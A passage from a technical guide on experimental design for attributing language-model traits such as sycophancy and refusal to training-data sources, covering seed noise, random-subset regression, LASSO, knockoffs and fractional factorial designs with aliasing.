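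Showing that a source does *not* matter usually takes even more runs. A comparison of two or three runs that finds no significant difference proves very little. Knopov and Shvai ask the experimenter to choose in advance a margin δ below which a difference is unimportant, and to declare two methods equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. For an 80 percent chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference is zero, each version needs about 17σ²/δ² runs. To show that source C changes sycophancy by less than 4 points, the experimenter would need 18 runs with C and 18 without.

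In the paper's case study, two runs per method would have had about a 3 percent chance of establishing equivalence, and an 80 percent chance required twelve runs per method. According to the paper, the formula is unreliable below five runs, so it recommends five whenever the formula gives a smaller number. If σ comes from a small pilot study, the paper found it safer to use the upper end of σ's confidence interval.

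### Noise in tests of attribution methods

Noise also lowers the measured accuracy of good predictions. Researchers usually evaluate influence functions and other attribution methods with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, each typically half of the full set. The LDS is the rank correlation between the outcomes and the method's predictions, averaged over many test questions. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Experimenters can evaluate a regression fitted to earlier retraining runs in the same way, as long as they use subsets that weren't used to fit it.

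Ideally, each outcome would be an average over all possible seeds, but in practice researchers use a few. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out the consequences. Training noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outcomes. It does increase the variance of the outcomes, which is in the denominator of the correlation. With *R* seeds per subset,

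observed correlation = ρ/√(1 + λ/*R*)

where ρ is the correlation without training noise and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the true outcomes between subsets. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation behaves similarly.) Vary and colleagues measured λ on three tasks. The last two columns show what a perfect set of predictions would score according to the formula.

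| Task | λ | Score with 1 seed | Score with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text prediction (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In the worked example, the true sycophancy score has a variance of 4² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 28 over the 256 versions, and the noise variance is 16, so λ is 16/28 = 0.57. Even the true formula for sycophancy would have a correlation of only 0.80 with the scores of single runs. For refusal, λ is 0.21 and the correlation would be 0.91.

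Adding more subsets doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate still converges to the wrong value. Training more seeds per subset reduces the error, but the same budget then covers fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues train at least two seeds per subset and use the differences between them to estimate the noise variance. They subtract this from the variance of the outcomes and recalculate the correlation. They tested the method on large collections of completed training runs, including 12,000 for the image task. With two seeds per subset, they could estimate the usual five-seed LDS just as accurately with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings.

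### A new data version or a second seed?

The trade-off is different when the aim is to estimate the effects of sources. Suppose the budget covers *N* runs, divided into *M* random versions of the data with *R* seeds each. A regression that includes only main effects leaves two kinds of error in a version's average score. One is noise, with variance σ²/*R*. The other is the part of the true score that the regression omits, mainly interactions, with variance ω². The variance of each estimated coefficient is then roughly

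(ω² + σ²/*R*)/*M* = (*R*ω² + σ²)/*N*

The noise term depends only on the total number of runs, not on how they are divided between versions and seeds. But the error from interactions that the regression omits averages out only over different versions, because a second seed of the same version repeats the same interactions. A new version is therefore more useful than a second seed if the regression omits any interactions, and equally useful if it omits none.

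For sycophancy in the worked example, ω² is 4, which comes from the interaction of B and D. The standard error of a main effect (twice that of its coefficient) is about 2.2 points with 16 versions and 2.4 with eight versions trained twice. For refusal, ω² is 25 and the standard errors are about 3.2 and 4.1 points. Eight versions are also too few to estimate eight main effects and an average.

The best number of seeds per version can depend on the cost of preparing each version. Preparation may be expensive, for example if the experimenter has to write neutral text to replace a source, whereas a second seed reuses the same data. With a fixed budget, two seeds per version are better than one when the cost of preparing a version, divided by the cost of one training run, exceeds 2ω²/σ². This threshold is 0.5 for sycophancy and about 3 for refusal.

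When an experiment compares just two versions, such as the full recipe with and without B, repeating each run with new seeds is the only way to reduce the training noise. Repeats are also the only direct way to measure that noise. Without them, the scatter around a regression mixes noise with omitted interactions, and in one factorial experiment a noise estimate made without repeats was wrong by a factor of six. Even training four versions twice each gives only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated standard deviation.

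Repeats can also expose an occasional bad run. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds scored nearly 8 points below the other two. Without repeats, a researcher could easily mistake a result like that for an effect of the run's training data.

A repeat has to be a new training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts snapshots from a single run as repeated measurements of that run, because they all share its random choices. Giving every run the same seed does not remove the noise either. Vary and colleagues explain that part of a seed's effect may be the same for all data subsets and cancel in comparisons, but another part can vary with the data.

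### Testing many traits and sources at once

Scoring another trait needs no extra training, but it adds a test for every source. The worked example has 16 main effects, eight for each trait, and 11 of them are zero. If the experimenter accepts any effect larger than 1.96 standard errors, each of those 11 has a 5 percent chance of becoming a false finding, and the chance of at least one is 43 percent if the tests are independent. Rosser and Lee scored seven habits, and Olmo 3's chat fine-tuning data have 22 sources. Testing each habit against each source would take 154 tests and produce seven or eight false findings on average if no source had any effect.

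False findings also tend to come in groups, because all the trait scores come from the same models and one unusual run can distort several scores at once. In the Greek experiment, the low-scoring seed did worse at logic and also left out the requested final line far more often. If three traits all seem to come from the same source, a single unusual run may explain all three.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent false-positive rate by the number of tests. With nine tests, as in one group of comparisons in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.77. This makes real effects harder to detect. For another comparison planned in the same work, the correction cut the chance of success from 52 percent to 19 percent.

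The loss is just as severe in the worked example. If each source is present in half of the 16 runs and the regression includes the real interactions, each main effect has a standard error of 2 points. Correcting for 16 tests raises the threshold from 3.9 points to 5.9. The chance of detecting A's 8-point effect falls from 98 percent to 85, while the chance of detecting each of the 4-point main effects of B and D falls from 52 percent to 17. If B passes the corrected threshold, its estimated effect must be at least 5.9 points, about one and a half times the true value.

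A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among reported findings. Knockoffs, which add decoy variables to a regression, are one way to do this. The experimenter can also search with a lenient threshold, then train new runs to test only the few sources that passed. The second round requires correcting for only those few tests, and its estimates aren't inflated by picking the largest effects in the first round.

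## Random subsets and regression

The simplest way to vary all the sources at once is to leave the choice to chance. In the worked example, the experimenter flips a coin for each of the eight sources, trains on those that come up heads, and records the model's sycophancy and refusal scores. After 16 such runs, a regression finds the nine numbers θ that best fit

score = θ₀ + θ_A*a* + θ_B*b* + … + θ_H*h*

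where *a* is 1 in runs with source A and 0 in the others. With fair coins, θ_A estimates A's main effect. Finally, the experimenter tests the equation by predicting the scores of new runs, on random subsets that played no part in the fit.

The equation omits interactions, but its coefficients can still be correct. Saunshi and colleagues prove that if each source enters independently with the same probability, the best-fitting coefficients equal the average effects at that probability, whatever the interactions. The interactions become prediction error. With unlimited runs, the additive equation would recover every main effect in the example exactly, but its predictions would correlate at only 0.93 with the true sycophancy scores and 0.82 with the true refusal scores.

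### From 50,000 images to eight sources

Ilyas and colleagues introduced the method in this form and called the fitted equation a datamodel. They wanted to predict how an image classifier would respond to a given test picture if trained on only part of CIFAR-10. Each of their 300,000 classifiers was trained on half the data, which took 17 seconds on one GPU. For every test picture, they recorded a margin, the classifier's raw score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one. The margin preserves information about the classifier's confidence that a record of right or wrong answers would lose.

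The researchers then fit a separate regression for each test picture, with 50,000 coefficients, one for each training image. They used the LASSO, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Regressions fit without the penalty on data from 300,000 models predicted less accurately than regressions fit with it on data from 10,000.

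The correlation above 0.99 mentioned earlier comes from a final test, in which the researchers trained 100 models on each new subset and averaged their margins. The correlation pools many test pictures, so it partly reflects that some pictures are easier than others, but they also found the linear relation within individual pictures.

All this took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,800 at $2 an hour. The same number of runs at the $18,400 price of fine-tuning the large Olmo 3 model would cost $5.5 billion. Ilyas and colleagues needed so many runs because they treated every image as a separate unit, and ordinary regression needs at least one run per coefficient. A source of 50,000 examples that is included or left out as a block needs only one coefficient. Eight sources and a constant need at least nine runs, and Olmo 3's 22 chat fine-tuning collections need at least 23.

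Retraining on this scale is infeasible when the units are single passages of text. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) applied datamodels to about 217 million passages of web text. It kept the additive equation but estimated the coefficients from the gradients of trained models instead of by mass retraining. Models trained on the passages it selected did as well as models trained on randomly chosen text with twice the compute. An additive equation can evidently be useful for choosing language-model data, even though it treats each passage's effect as independent of the rest of the training set.

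### Sixteen coin-flip runs

Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets of exactly half the images, which would be a mistake with eight sources. If every run includes exactly four sources, the indicators always add up to 4, so the regression can't separate an equal rise in all eight effects from a change in the constant. It can estimate only the differences between sources. Using a separate coin flip to decide whether each source is included avoids this problem.

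They also leave the design unbalanced. By chance, A may be on in ten runs out of 16, and B may be present in eight of those ten. The regression then has few runs in which A and B differ, and its estimates of their effects become less precise. Compared with a design in which every source is on in half the runs and no two sources overlap more than they should, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of about

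*N*/(*N* − *k* − 2)

for *N* runs and *k* sources. With 16 runs and eight sources the factor is 16/6 = 2.67, which raises the standard error of a main effect from 2 points to 3.3. The penalty shrinks quickly as runs are added:

| Runs | Variance factor | Standard error, balanced | Standard error, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.00 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 2.67 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
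| 64 | 1.19 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With 64 runs, choosing subsets at random adds only about 19 percent to the variance compared with a balanced design. A random design needs roughly *k* + 2 more runs than a balanced one to reach the same variance. For example, it takes about 26 random runs to match 16 balanced ones, and at $18,400 each, the extra ten cost $184,000.

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the result behind this formula for normally distributed inputs. The formula deducts one more run for fitting the constant. It slightly overestimates the variance for on/off inputs. For a single source and 16 coin flips, averaging over every possible outcome gives a variance factor of 1.08, whereas the formula gives 1.23. Replacing the *N* in the numerator with *N* − 2 reproduces the 1.08 and lowers the eight-source standard error to about 3.1 points. The standard error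 can't be much lower than that, because a general bound proved by Mourtada implies a minimum of 2.8.

Some draws make it impossible for a regression to isolate every source's effect. For example, two sources may be on in exactly the same runs, or one may be on in all 16. With eight fair coins and 16 runs, about one draw in 800 fails in this way. The relative precision of every estimate depends only on the list of subsets, so the experimenter can easily avoid such failures by having a computer draw thousands of lists before the first run and keeping the best.

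With so few runs, a cruder analysis does about as well as the regression. The experimenter can subtract the average score without a source from the average score with it. This leaves the effects of the other sources in the noise, but it estimates one number instead of nine. For sycophancy, the standard error is about 2.7 points for A and 3.4 for an inactive source such as C, no worse than the regression's. At 64 runs, the regression's standard error for C is clearly lower, at 1.2 points against 1.7. Industrial experimenters used random designs in the 1950s under the name "random balance". *Quick Analysis Methods for Random Balance Screening Experiments* (Anscombe, 1959) also recommended a simple test of one factor at a time. It suggested using at least eight times as many runs as any factor has settings, which means at least 16 runs for on/off sources.

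### What happens to the interactions

Omitted interactions act as extra noise, as the previous section assumed, because in a random design they overlap with the sources only by chance. Suppose B and D raise sycophancy beyond their main effects when both are on or both are off, and A happens to be on in most of those runs. If A's setting (+1 or −1) matches the product of B's and D's settings in ten runs and differs from it in six, the overlap is (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25. The simple difference between averages then adds a quarter of the 4-point B–D interaction to A's estimated effect, making A appear 1 point stronger than it is. Another draw might make A appear a point weaker. The overlap averages zero across draws and has a typical size of 1/√16 with 16 runs, so it shrinks as the experimenter adds subsets.

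The previous section's standard errors of 2.2 points for sycophancy and 3.2 for refusal already include this extra noise. Imbalance raises them to 3.7 and 5.2. The regression would detect A's effect on sycophancy about 60 percent of the time, and the main effects of B and D about 20 percent of the time. A balanced design with the right interactions in the model would raise these rates to 98 and 52 percent. The advantage of the random design is that no source's estimated effect includes the whole interaction between two other sources, except in a very unlucky draw.

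The 16-run equation is useless for predicting the true sycophancy score, because the errors in its nine coefficients accumulate. Its predictions have an error variance of a little over 30, compared with 28 for guessing the average for every version. With 64 runs, the equation's error variance falls to about 7.

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to measure how much an additive equation must miss without fitting one. They train one model on a random subset and another on a partly redrawn copy, in which each item keeps its status with probability ρ and otherwise gets a new coin flip. They multiply the two models' outputs and average over many such pairs. In the worked example, the average product for sycophancy would be

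676 + 24ρ + 4ρ²

The constant is the squared average score, the second term comes from the main effects, and the third comes from the interaction of B and D. Repeating the procedure at a few values of ρ separates the three terms. The number of models needed depends on the accuracy required, not the number of items, so the method is attractive for thousands of items but not for eight.

They applied it to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and for almost half of them the interactions made up less than 10 percent of the total. But the total includes the constant. In the example, interactions would make up only 5 percent of the total for refusal by the same measure, although they account for a third of the variance between versions.

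### How large the subsets should be

Including each source in half the runs gives the most precise effect estimates for a given number of runs, because the variance of an estimate is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of including a source. Raising *p* to three-quarters increases the variance by a third and the standard error from 3.3 points to 3.8. It also makes a failed draw far more likely. Each source has a 1 percent chance of being included in all 16 runs, and in total about 9 percent of draws fail.

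The fraction also determines what kind of influence the experiment can find. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a test picture of a plane against a blue sky. Large random subsets have the redundancy problem described earlier, because they still contain many similar pictures. Small subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. Large subsets work better for an unusual test picture that depends on two or three training images, because small subsets nearly always lack those images and so much else varies that their effect is hard to isolate. Consistent with this, the researchers found that datamodels fitted on tenths of CIFAR-10 sometimes identified near-duplicates of a test picture that datamodels fitted on halves missed, and sometimes the reverse.

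### Mixing probabilities

Lin and colleagues draw *p* for each run from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then include each source with that probability. They aim to estimate the average marginal effect defined earlier, with equal weight on each value of *p*.

An ordinary regression on zeros and ones would no longer estimate it. A run with a high *p* contains more of every source, so the sources' indicators rise and fall together. Regression also gives extra weight to runs with *p* near one-half, where inclusion varies most. Lin and colleagues solve both problems by recoding the indicators. In a run with probability *p*, a source counts as

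1/(√*v* × *p*) if it is included, and −1/(√*v* × (1 − *p*)) if it is left out

where *v* is the average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 5.21 for these four probabilities. At *p* = 0.2, an included source counts as 2.19 and an omitted one as −0.55. The inclusions are rarer but count for more, so the average is zero at every *p* and the columns are no longer correlated. Each fitted coefficient, multiplied by √*v* = 2.28, estimates the average marginal effect.

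For a source like A, whose effect is the same whichever other sources are included, the mixture leaves the average effect unchanged and adds about 30 percent to the variance. The mixture is worth the added variance when many sources are redundant. For the five interchangeable safety collections considered earlier, it raises the average effect of each from 1.25 points to 2.8.

The gain can be much larger in practice. In one test, Lin and colleagues used a handwriting dataset with 3,578 sources, each a different writer, and corrupted the data of 10 of them. With a fixed inclusion probability of one-half, their method found 8 percent of the corrupted sources. With mixed probabilities and the same number of models, it found 79 percent. Neither version flagged any uncorrupted sources.

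### Many sources, few of them active

Lin and colleagues also fit their regression with the LASSO, which works even with fewer runs than sources. Saunshi and colleagues show that when sources enter independently and runs are plentiful, the LASSO penalty moves every coefficient toward zero by the same amount and sets the smaller ones to zero. If the penalty shrinks coefficients by 3 points, A's estimated effect on sycophancy would be 5 and those of B and D would be 1 each. If it shrinks them by 5 points, the estimates for B and D would be zero. The LASSO is therefore better at choosing sources than at measuring their effects. Fitting an ordinary regression to the chosen sources afterward removes the shrinkage, but Ilyas and colleagues warn that its confidence intervals can be badly wrong if both regressions use the same runs.

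If only *s* of the *k* sources have any effect, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *s* log *k* (*k* log *N* in the paper's notation), so doubling the number of candidate sources adds only a fixed number of runs. In one test, Lin and colleagues divided a large image collection into 5,025 sources by web address and planted doctored pictures in five of them. With 739 models, they found 78 percent of the doctored sources and flagged no others. Ordinary regression would have needed more than 5,000 models.

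The proof assumes that the remaining effects are zero or very small, and that the inclusion probabilities aren't close to 0 or 1, where the recoded values become very large. It also assumes that the penalty is the right size, which nobody knows. Lin and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, fitting on some of the runs and checking the predictions on the rest. The proof doesn't cover penalties chosen this way.

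The proof also doesn't give the constant in front of *s* log *k*. The experiments used constants between 8 and 48, with logarithms to base 2. Even a constant of 8 would mean 72 runs for three active sources out of eight, which is enough for ordinary regression to work well. The bound is therefore not useful for eight sources, though it is for hundreds or thousands.

Lin and colleagues use knockoffs to limit false findings. They give every source a decoy, an extra column of coin flips with the same probability but no influence on the training. They then subtract the decoy's coefficient from the source's, counting negative coefficients as zero. If a source has no effect, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of sources with a difference below some negative threshold estimates how many inactive sources are above the matching positive one. They raise the positive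 threshold until the estimated share of false findings is low enough. In a test with 20 doctored pictures among some 50,000, using decoys raised the share of findings that were correct from 80 percent to 95 percent, but lowered the share of doctored pictures found from 64 percent to 59 percent.

Knockoffs don't suit small experiments. With eight sources, eight decoys and a constant, the regression has to estimate 17 coefficients from 16 runs. With a 10 percent limit on false findings, each source that scores below its decoy would also have to be offset by ten that score above theirs.

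The same runs can also be used to study both groups of sources and the individual sources within them. Lin and colleagues sorted 307,159 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups by the date of their first review and corrupted the reviews of 15 people in two of the groups. For each run, they drew a random set of groups, then a random set of reviewers within them. They used one regression to identify suspect groups and a second to look for individuals within only those groups. With 1,588 models, this method found about 60 percent of the corrupted reviewers with almost no false positives, while a single regression on all reviewers found none. A language-model developer could likewise treat "safety data" as a group and the separate safety collections as its members.

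### Convenience, and effects too small to find

Random designs are flexible. They work with 17 runs or 23, whereas balanced designs exist only for certain numbers of runs. If the money runs out early or a run crashes, the completed runs still form a random design, and if more money arrives, the experimenter can draw more subsets. There is also no practical limit on the number of traits that can be studied with the same runs. Ilyas and colleagues fitted 60,000 regressions, one for each test and training image in CIFAR-10, to the same pool of models. An experimenter who keeps the trained models can score them years later for a trait that nobody had thought of when they were trained.

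No analysis of the runs can make up for effects that are spread thinly over many sources. Suppose 1,000 sources each raise sycophancy by 0.05 points. Together they add 50 points, but ordinary regression would need about 270,000 runs to detect a given one with 90 percent probability. The LASSO does no better, because *s* now equals *k*. Lin and colleagues extend their proof to cases with a few large effects and many small ones, but the accuracy it guarantees then has a limit that depends on the sum of the small effects.

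They saw something similar when they moved from planted pictures to a classifier's ordinary predictions. For 4 of 39 test pictures, the LASSO had not reached a solution after an hour. They suggest that no sparse solution may have existed. For the other 35, they deleted the training images the method had singled out and retrained. The classifier became less confident but often gave the same label, presumably because many other images of the same kind still supported it.

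Some traits of language models may be just as diffuse. Rosser and Lee guessed that almost any assistant-like text would bring out a model's use of bold type. If so, a regression on single collections would find only small effects. The experimenter can instead merge the 1,000 sources into ten blocks of 100. Each block would then have an effect of 5 points, which a few dozen runs can detect. The experiment would show that all ten blocks contribute about equally, which is good evidence that the trait has no single source.

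## Factorial designs and the aliasing of interactions

Coin flips balance the sources only on average, and with just 16 runs, most draws are noticeably lopsided. A *factorial design* balances them exactly. A full factorial trains a model on every combination of the sources, while a fractional factorial uses a carefully chosen subset, such as 16 of the 256 combinations of eight sources. In both, each source is present in exactly half the runs, and every other source is equally common in the runs with it and the runs without it. Subtracting the average score without a source from the average with it therefore removes the main effects of all the other sources.

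### Changing every source at once

A more obvious plan is to remove the sources one at a time. With 16 runs, the experimenter could train on the full mixture eight times and once without each of the eight sources. Each source's effect is then estimated as the difference between one run and an average of eight, with a variance of 16 × (1 + 1/8) = 18 and a standard error of 4.2 points. A balanced design compares eight runs with the source to eight without it, so the variance is 16 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 4 and the standard error is 2.0 points. The variance is 4.5 times smaller because all 16 runs contribute to all eight estimates, whereas each removal run contributes to only one. Single removals would need 60 runs to be as precise, 20 of the full mixture and 5 of each removal.

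Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace this argument to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who recommended factorial designs for field trials in the early twentieth century. Fisher thought it was even more important that varying the other ingredients bases a conclusion about one ingredient on many conditions instead of one. A source that raises sycophancy on average over 16 different mixtures is more likely to raise it in the next mixture than a source that raised it in the only mixture tested.

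The same runs also measure interactions as precisely as main effects. Adding B's interaction with D to B's main effect gives B's effect when D is on, and subtracting it gives B's effect when D is off. As Frank Yates pointed out, these conditional effects have √2 times the standard error of a main effect, so with 16 runs their standard error is 2.8 points.

Single removals do have one advantage, because they measure leave-one-out effects directly, while the balanced design measures half-filled averages that the experimenter has to convert. If only B and D can interact, the conversion adds little error, as above. If B might interact with all seven other sources, the experimenter has to add seven estimated interactions to B's main effect, and the errors accumulate. With 64 runs in a design that can estimate all the pairwise interactions, the converted effect has a standard error of 2.8 points.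 With 64 runs of single removals (16 of the full mixture and 6 of each removal), the standard error would be 1.9 points. A developer who wants only leave-one-out effects, and is unwilling to assume that any interaction is zero, should therefore remove sources one at a time.

### A two-by-two experiment on language models

The smallest factorial design has two factors and four combinations. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used one to investigate whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to the same treatment with a "10% mortality rate".

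Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each model had originally been fine-tuned on one of the datasets. They trained each model on each dataset, a procedure they call cross-tuning, with three seeds for each combination. To save compute, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

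They then scored each of the 12 models on 32 biases. Most tests compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version designed to provoke the bias. In the anchoring test, for example, the second version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 percent of a budget, and the score measured how much this question raised the allocation the model chose. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic bias.

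The silhouette score measured how well each label separated the models into groups, with each model's 32 scores treated as a point in space. The score is near 1 when every point is much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap completely. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Only grouping by pretrained model differed significantly from chance. The original fine-tuned models had opposite biases on two of the tests, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the bias direction of their pretrained model.

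Pretraining seems to have mattered more than instruction data, but two models with different pretraining were on average only about 12 percent farther apart than two with the same pretraining. When the researchers used about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the instruction data also had a significant effect (0.034, against 0.066 for pretraining). OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining data. Training only a few added weights might have limited the influence of the instruction data, although Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

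The pretrained model and the instruction data may also interact. In this experiment, the choice of instruction data separated the OLMo models from one another but hardly separated the T5 models. Clustering by one label at a time can't measure this interaction. A standard factorial analysis would estimate it for each bias, along with the two main effects.

### Three sources in four runs

A full factorial soon becomes too expensive, and running only a fraction of it saves money but gives up some of the information. For sources B, D and C from the worked example, with the other five off, a full factorial would take eight runs. A four-run fraction uses all four combinations of B and D and sets C to the product of their signs, with +1 for on and −1 for off. C is then on when B and D are both on or both off.

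| Run | B | D | C = B × D | True sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | 20 |
| 2 | on | off | off | 20 |
| 3 | off | on | off | 20 |
| 4 | on | on | on | 28 |

The average score is 24 in the two runs with B and 20 in the two without it, so B's estimated main effect is 4, which is correct. D's estimated effect of 4 is also correct. But C appears to have an effect of 4 too, even though it has no influence on sycophancy, because the average score is 24 in the runs with C (1 and 4) and 20 in the runs without it (2 and 3).

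The equation 22 + 2*x*_B + 2*x*_D + 2*x*_C fits all four scores perfectly, even though its last term should be an interaction between B and D. The effect of C is *aliased* with that interaction, meaning that their columns of signs are identical and no analysis of the data can tell them apart.

The experimenter can work out all the aliases before training anything. The product of the three signs is +1 in every run, which statisticians write as

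I = BCD

where I stands for a column of plus signs. This is the *defining relation* of the design, and BCD is its only word. Multiplying both sides by a letter gives that letter's alias, because any sign times itself is +1:

B = CD, C = BD, D = BC

Each estimate is the sum of the effects on the two sides. C's apparent effect is its own effect of 0 plus the B–D interaction of 4. If the experimenter had chosen the other four runs of the full factorial, where C has the opposite sign, C would have appeared to *lower* sycophancy by 4 points.

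Woods and Lewis note that aliased effects can add up, making an inactive source look active, or cancel, making an active source look inactive. Cancellation could occur with refusal, where F and G have an interaction of −10 points. If a third safety collection truly raised refusal by 10 points and its column matched the F–G interaction, its estimated effect would be zero.

### Resolution, and eight sources in sixteen runs

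The length of the shortest word in the defining relation determines how serious the aliasing is. Statisticians call this length the *resolution* of the design and write it in Roman numerals.

| Resolution | Main effects | Interactions of two sources | Most sources in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Some aliased with interactions of two sources | Some aliased with main effects | 15 |
| IV | Aliased only with interactions of three or more sources | Some aliased with one another | 8 |
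| V | Aliased only with interactions of four or more sources | Aliased only with interactions of three or more sources | 5 |

The four-run design has resolution III. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a resolution IV experiment on the stability of a chemical product. The experiment varied four factors (acid concentration, catalyst concentration, temperature and monomer concentration) over eight runs, with the defining relation I = ABCD. No main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, but AB is aliased with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC.

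Aliasing is much milder in half of a larger factorial. ENACT, one of the trials that Walwyn and colleagues describe, used 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to the performance feedback given to clinicians and managers. The investigators could estimate all the main effects and two-way interactions, as long as interactions of four or more changes were negligible.

The statistical software company SAS recommends a resolution V design if the budget allows it. Otherwise, it recommends resolution IV, followed by more runs if an aliased interaction turns out to be large. Eight sources have 8 main effects and 28 two-source interactions, so estimating them and the average takes at least 37 runs. The number of runs in a fractional design of this type must be a power of two, and the smallest one with resolution V has 64. At $18,400 a run, that costs about $1.2 million, compared with $294,000 for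 16 runs.

Sixteen runs are enough for resolution IV. The experimenter writes down all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, then sets the other four sources by multiplying signs:

E = BCD, F = ACD, G = ABC, H = ABD

The eight main effects and the average use 9 of the 16 available numbers. The 28 interactions have to share the other seven, so they fall into seven groups of four:

| Aliased interactions | True sum for sycophancy | True sum for refusal |
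|---|---|---|
| AB, CG, DH, EF | 0 | 0 |
| AC, BG, DF, EH | 0 | 0 |
| AD, BH, CF, EG | 0 | 0 |
| AE, BF, CH, DG | 0 | 0 |
| AF, BE, CD, GH | 0 | 0 |
| AG, BC, DE, FH | 0 | 0 |
| AH, BD, CE, FG | 4 | −10 |

The estimates of all eight main effects are now correct except for noise. The last group shows that some interaction affects sycophancy, but it could be any of four. To choose among them, experimenters usually rely on *effect heredity*, the tendency of interactions to involve sources that also have main effects. A, B and D have main effects on sycophancy, and BD is the only interaction in the group that involves two of them, so heredity correctly suggests BD. For refusal, only F and G have main effects, so heredity correctly suggests FG.

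Heredity works especially well in a resolution IV design because aliased pairs never share a source. (If AB were aliased with AC, B would have to be aliased with C.) When only three sources are active, any two of their pairs share a source, so their interactions are never aliased with each other. Four active sources can produce aliased interactions. For example, if A, B, D and H all had main effects, the aliased interactions AH and BD would be equally plausible. An experimenter who already suspects that two sources interact can assign the letters so that the pairs aliased with theirs are implausible.

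The choice of products matters as much as the number of runs. Setting H = BD instead of H = ABD would also give a balanced 16-run design, but its resolution would be III. H would appear to raise sycophancy by 4 points.

This design has one run with all eight sources, one with none, and fourteen with exactly four. If the experimenter rescales the remaining sources to a fixed total, the empty run may be impossible to train because it has no sources to rescale. Reversing any one source's settings in every run avoids this problem. The runs then contain one, three, five or seven sources, and the groups of aliases stay the same except for some changes of sign.

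### Mirrored runs remove aliasing, but repeats do not

In the four-run design, the experimenter can separate C from the interaction of B and D with a *fold-over*, which means training four more runs with every setting reversed. Reversing every sign changes the sign of each source but not of a product of two, since two minus signs make a plus. In the reversed runs, C's column is therefore the opposite of the B–D column, and C appears to have an effect of −4. The average of the two estimates, 0, is the effect of C. Half their difference, 4, is the interaction.

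Folding over any resolution III design in this way raises it to at least resolution IV but doubles the number of runs. *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, a guide to the statistician's work, describes fold-over as an example of sequential assembly, in which the experimenter adds a new block of runs to a completed one if the results show that more are needed.

The 16-run design for eight sources is a fold-over, because every run in it has a mirror image. The experimenter can first train the eight runs that include H, which give rough estimates for the other seven sources, and then train their mirror images. But if anything else changes between the two batches, such as the model that grades the answers, the change will look like an effect of H.

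Repeating the same runs with more seeds can't separate aliased effects. If each of four runs is repeated ten times, two columns that match in the original four also match in all 40. C's apparent effect of 4 points would still be wrong, but it would look more certain because its standard error would be only 1.3.

### Known errors or scattered ones

In a regular fraction, as Woods and Lewis explain, an omitted interaction either matches an estimated column completely or doesn't overlap with it at all. When the subsets are chosen at random, the interaction overlaps partly with nearly every column.

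Both designs contain about the same amount of error in total, but the fraction puts the whole 4-point interaction of B and D into one comparison, while a random design typically adds about 1 point to every source. (Some other balanced designs, called Plackett–Burman designs, also spread interactions over many columns.)

A fractional design lets the experimenter choose which comparison the error affects. In the resolution IV design, the interaction of B and D affects a comparison that isn't assigned to any source, so it doesn't bias any main effect. Anscombe's related objection to random designs is that they may work well on average, but the experimenter has to rely on one particular draw.

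The advantage of the random design is that the usual standard error accounts for omitted interactions, which scatter the scores more widely around the fitted equation. An aliased interaction in a fraction doesn't increase the standard error. If the experimenter wrongly assumes that this interaction is zero, the estimate will look precise but be biased, and repeating the experiment will reproduce the bias. A fraction is therefore better when the experimenter can say which interactions are plausible, and random subsets are safer when there are many sources and little is known about them.

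### Five switches in a small language model

Sengupta (2026, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*) trained language models in a fractional factorial design. The factors were parts of the model and its training method, not data sources, and the outcome was prediction error, not a trait. But the design would work the same way for five sources.

Each of five published improvements could be on or off:

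- G adds a gate to the model's attention layers.
- M replaces the usual training algorithm with one called Muon.
- S adds extra normalization, which keeps the model's internal values in a stable range.
- E divides layers into "experts", only a few of which process each token.
- H replaces most of the attention layers with another kind of memory.

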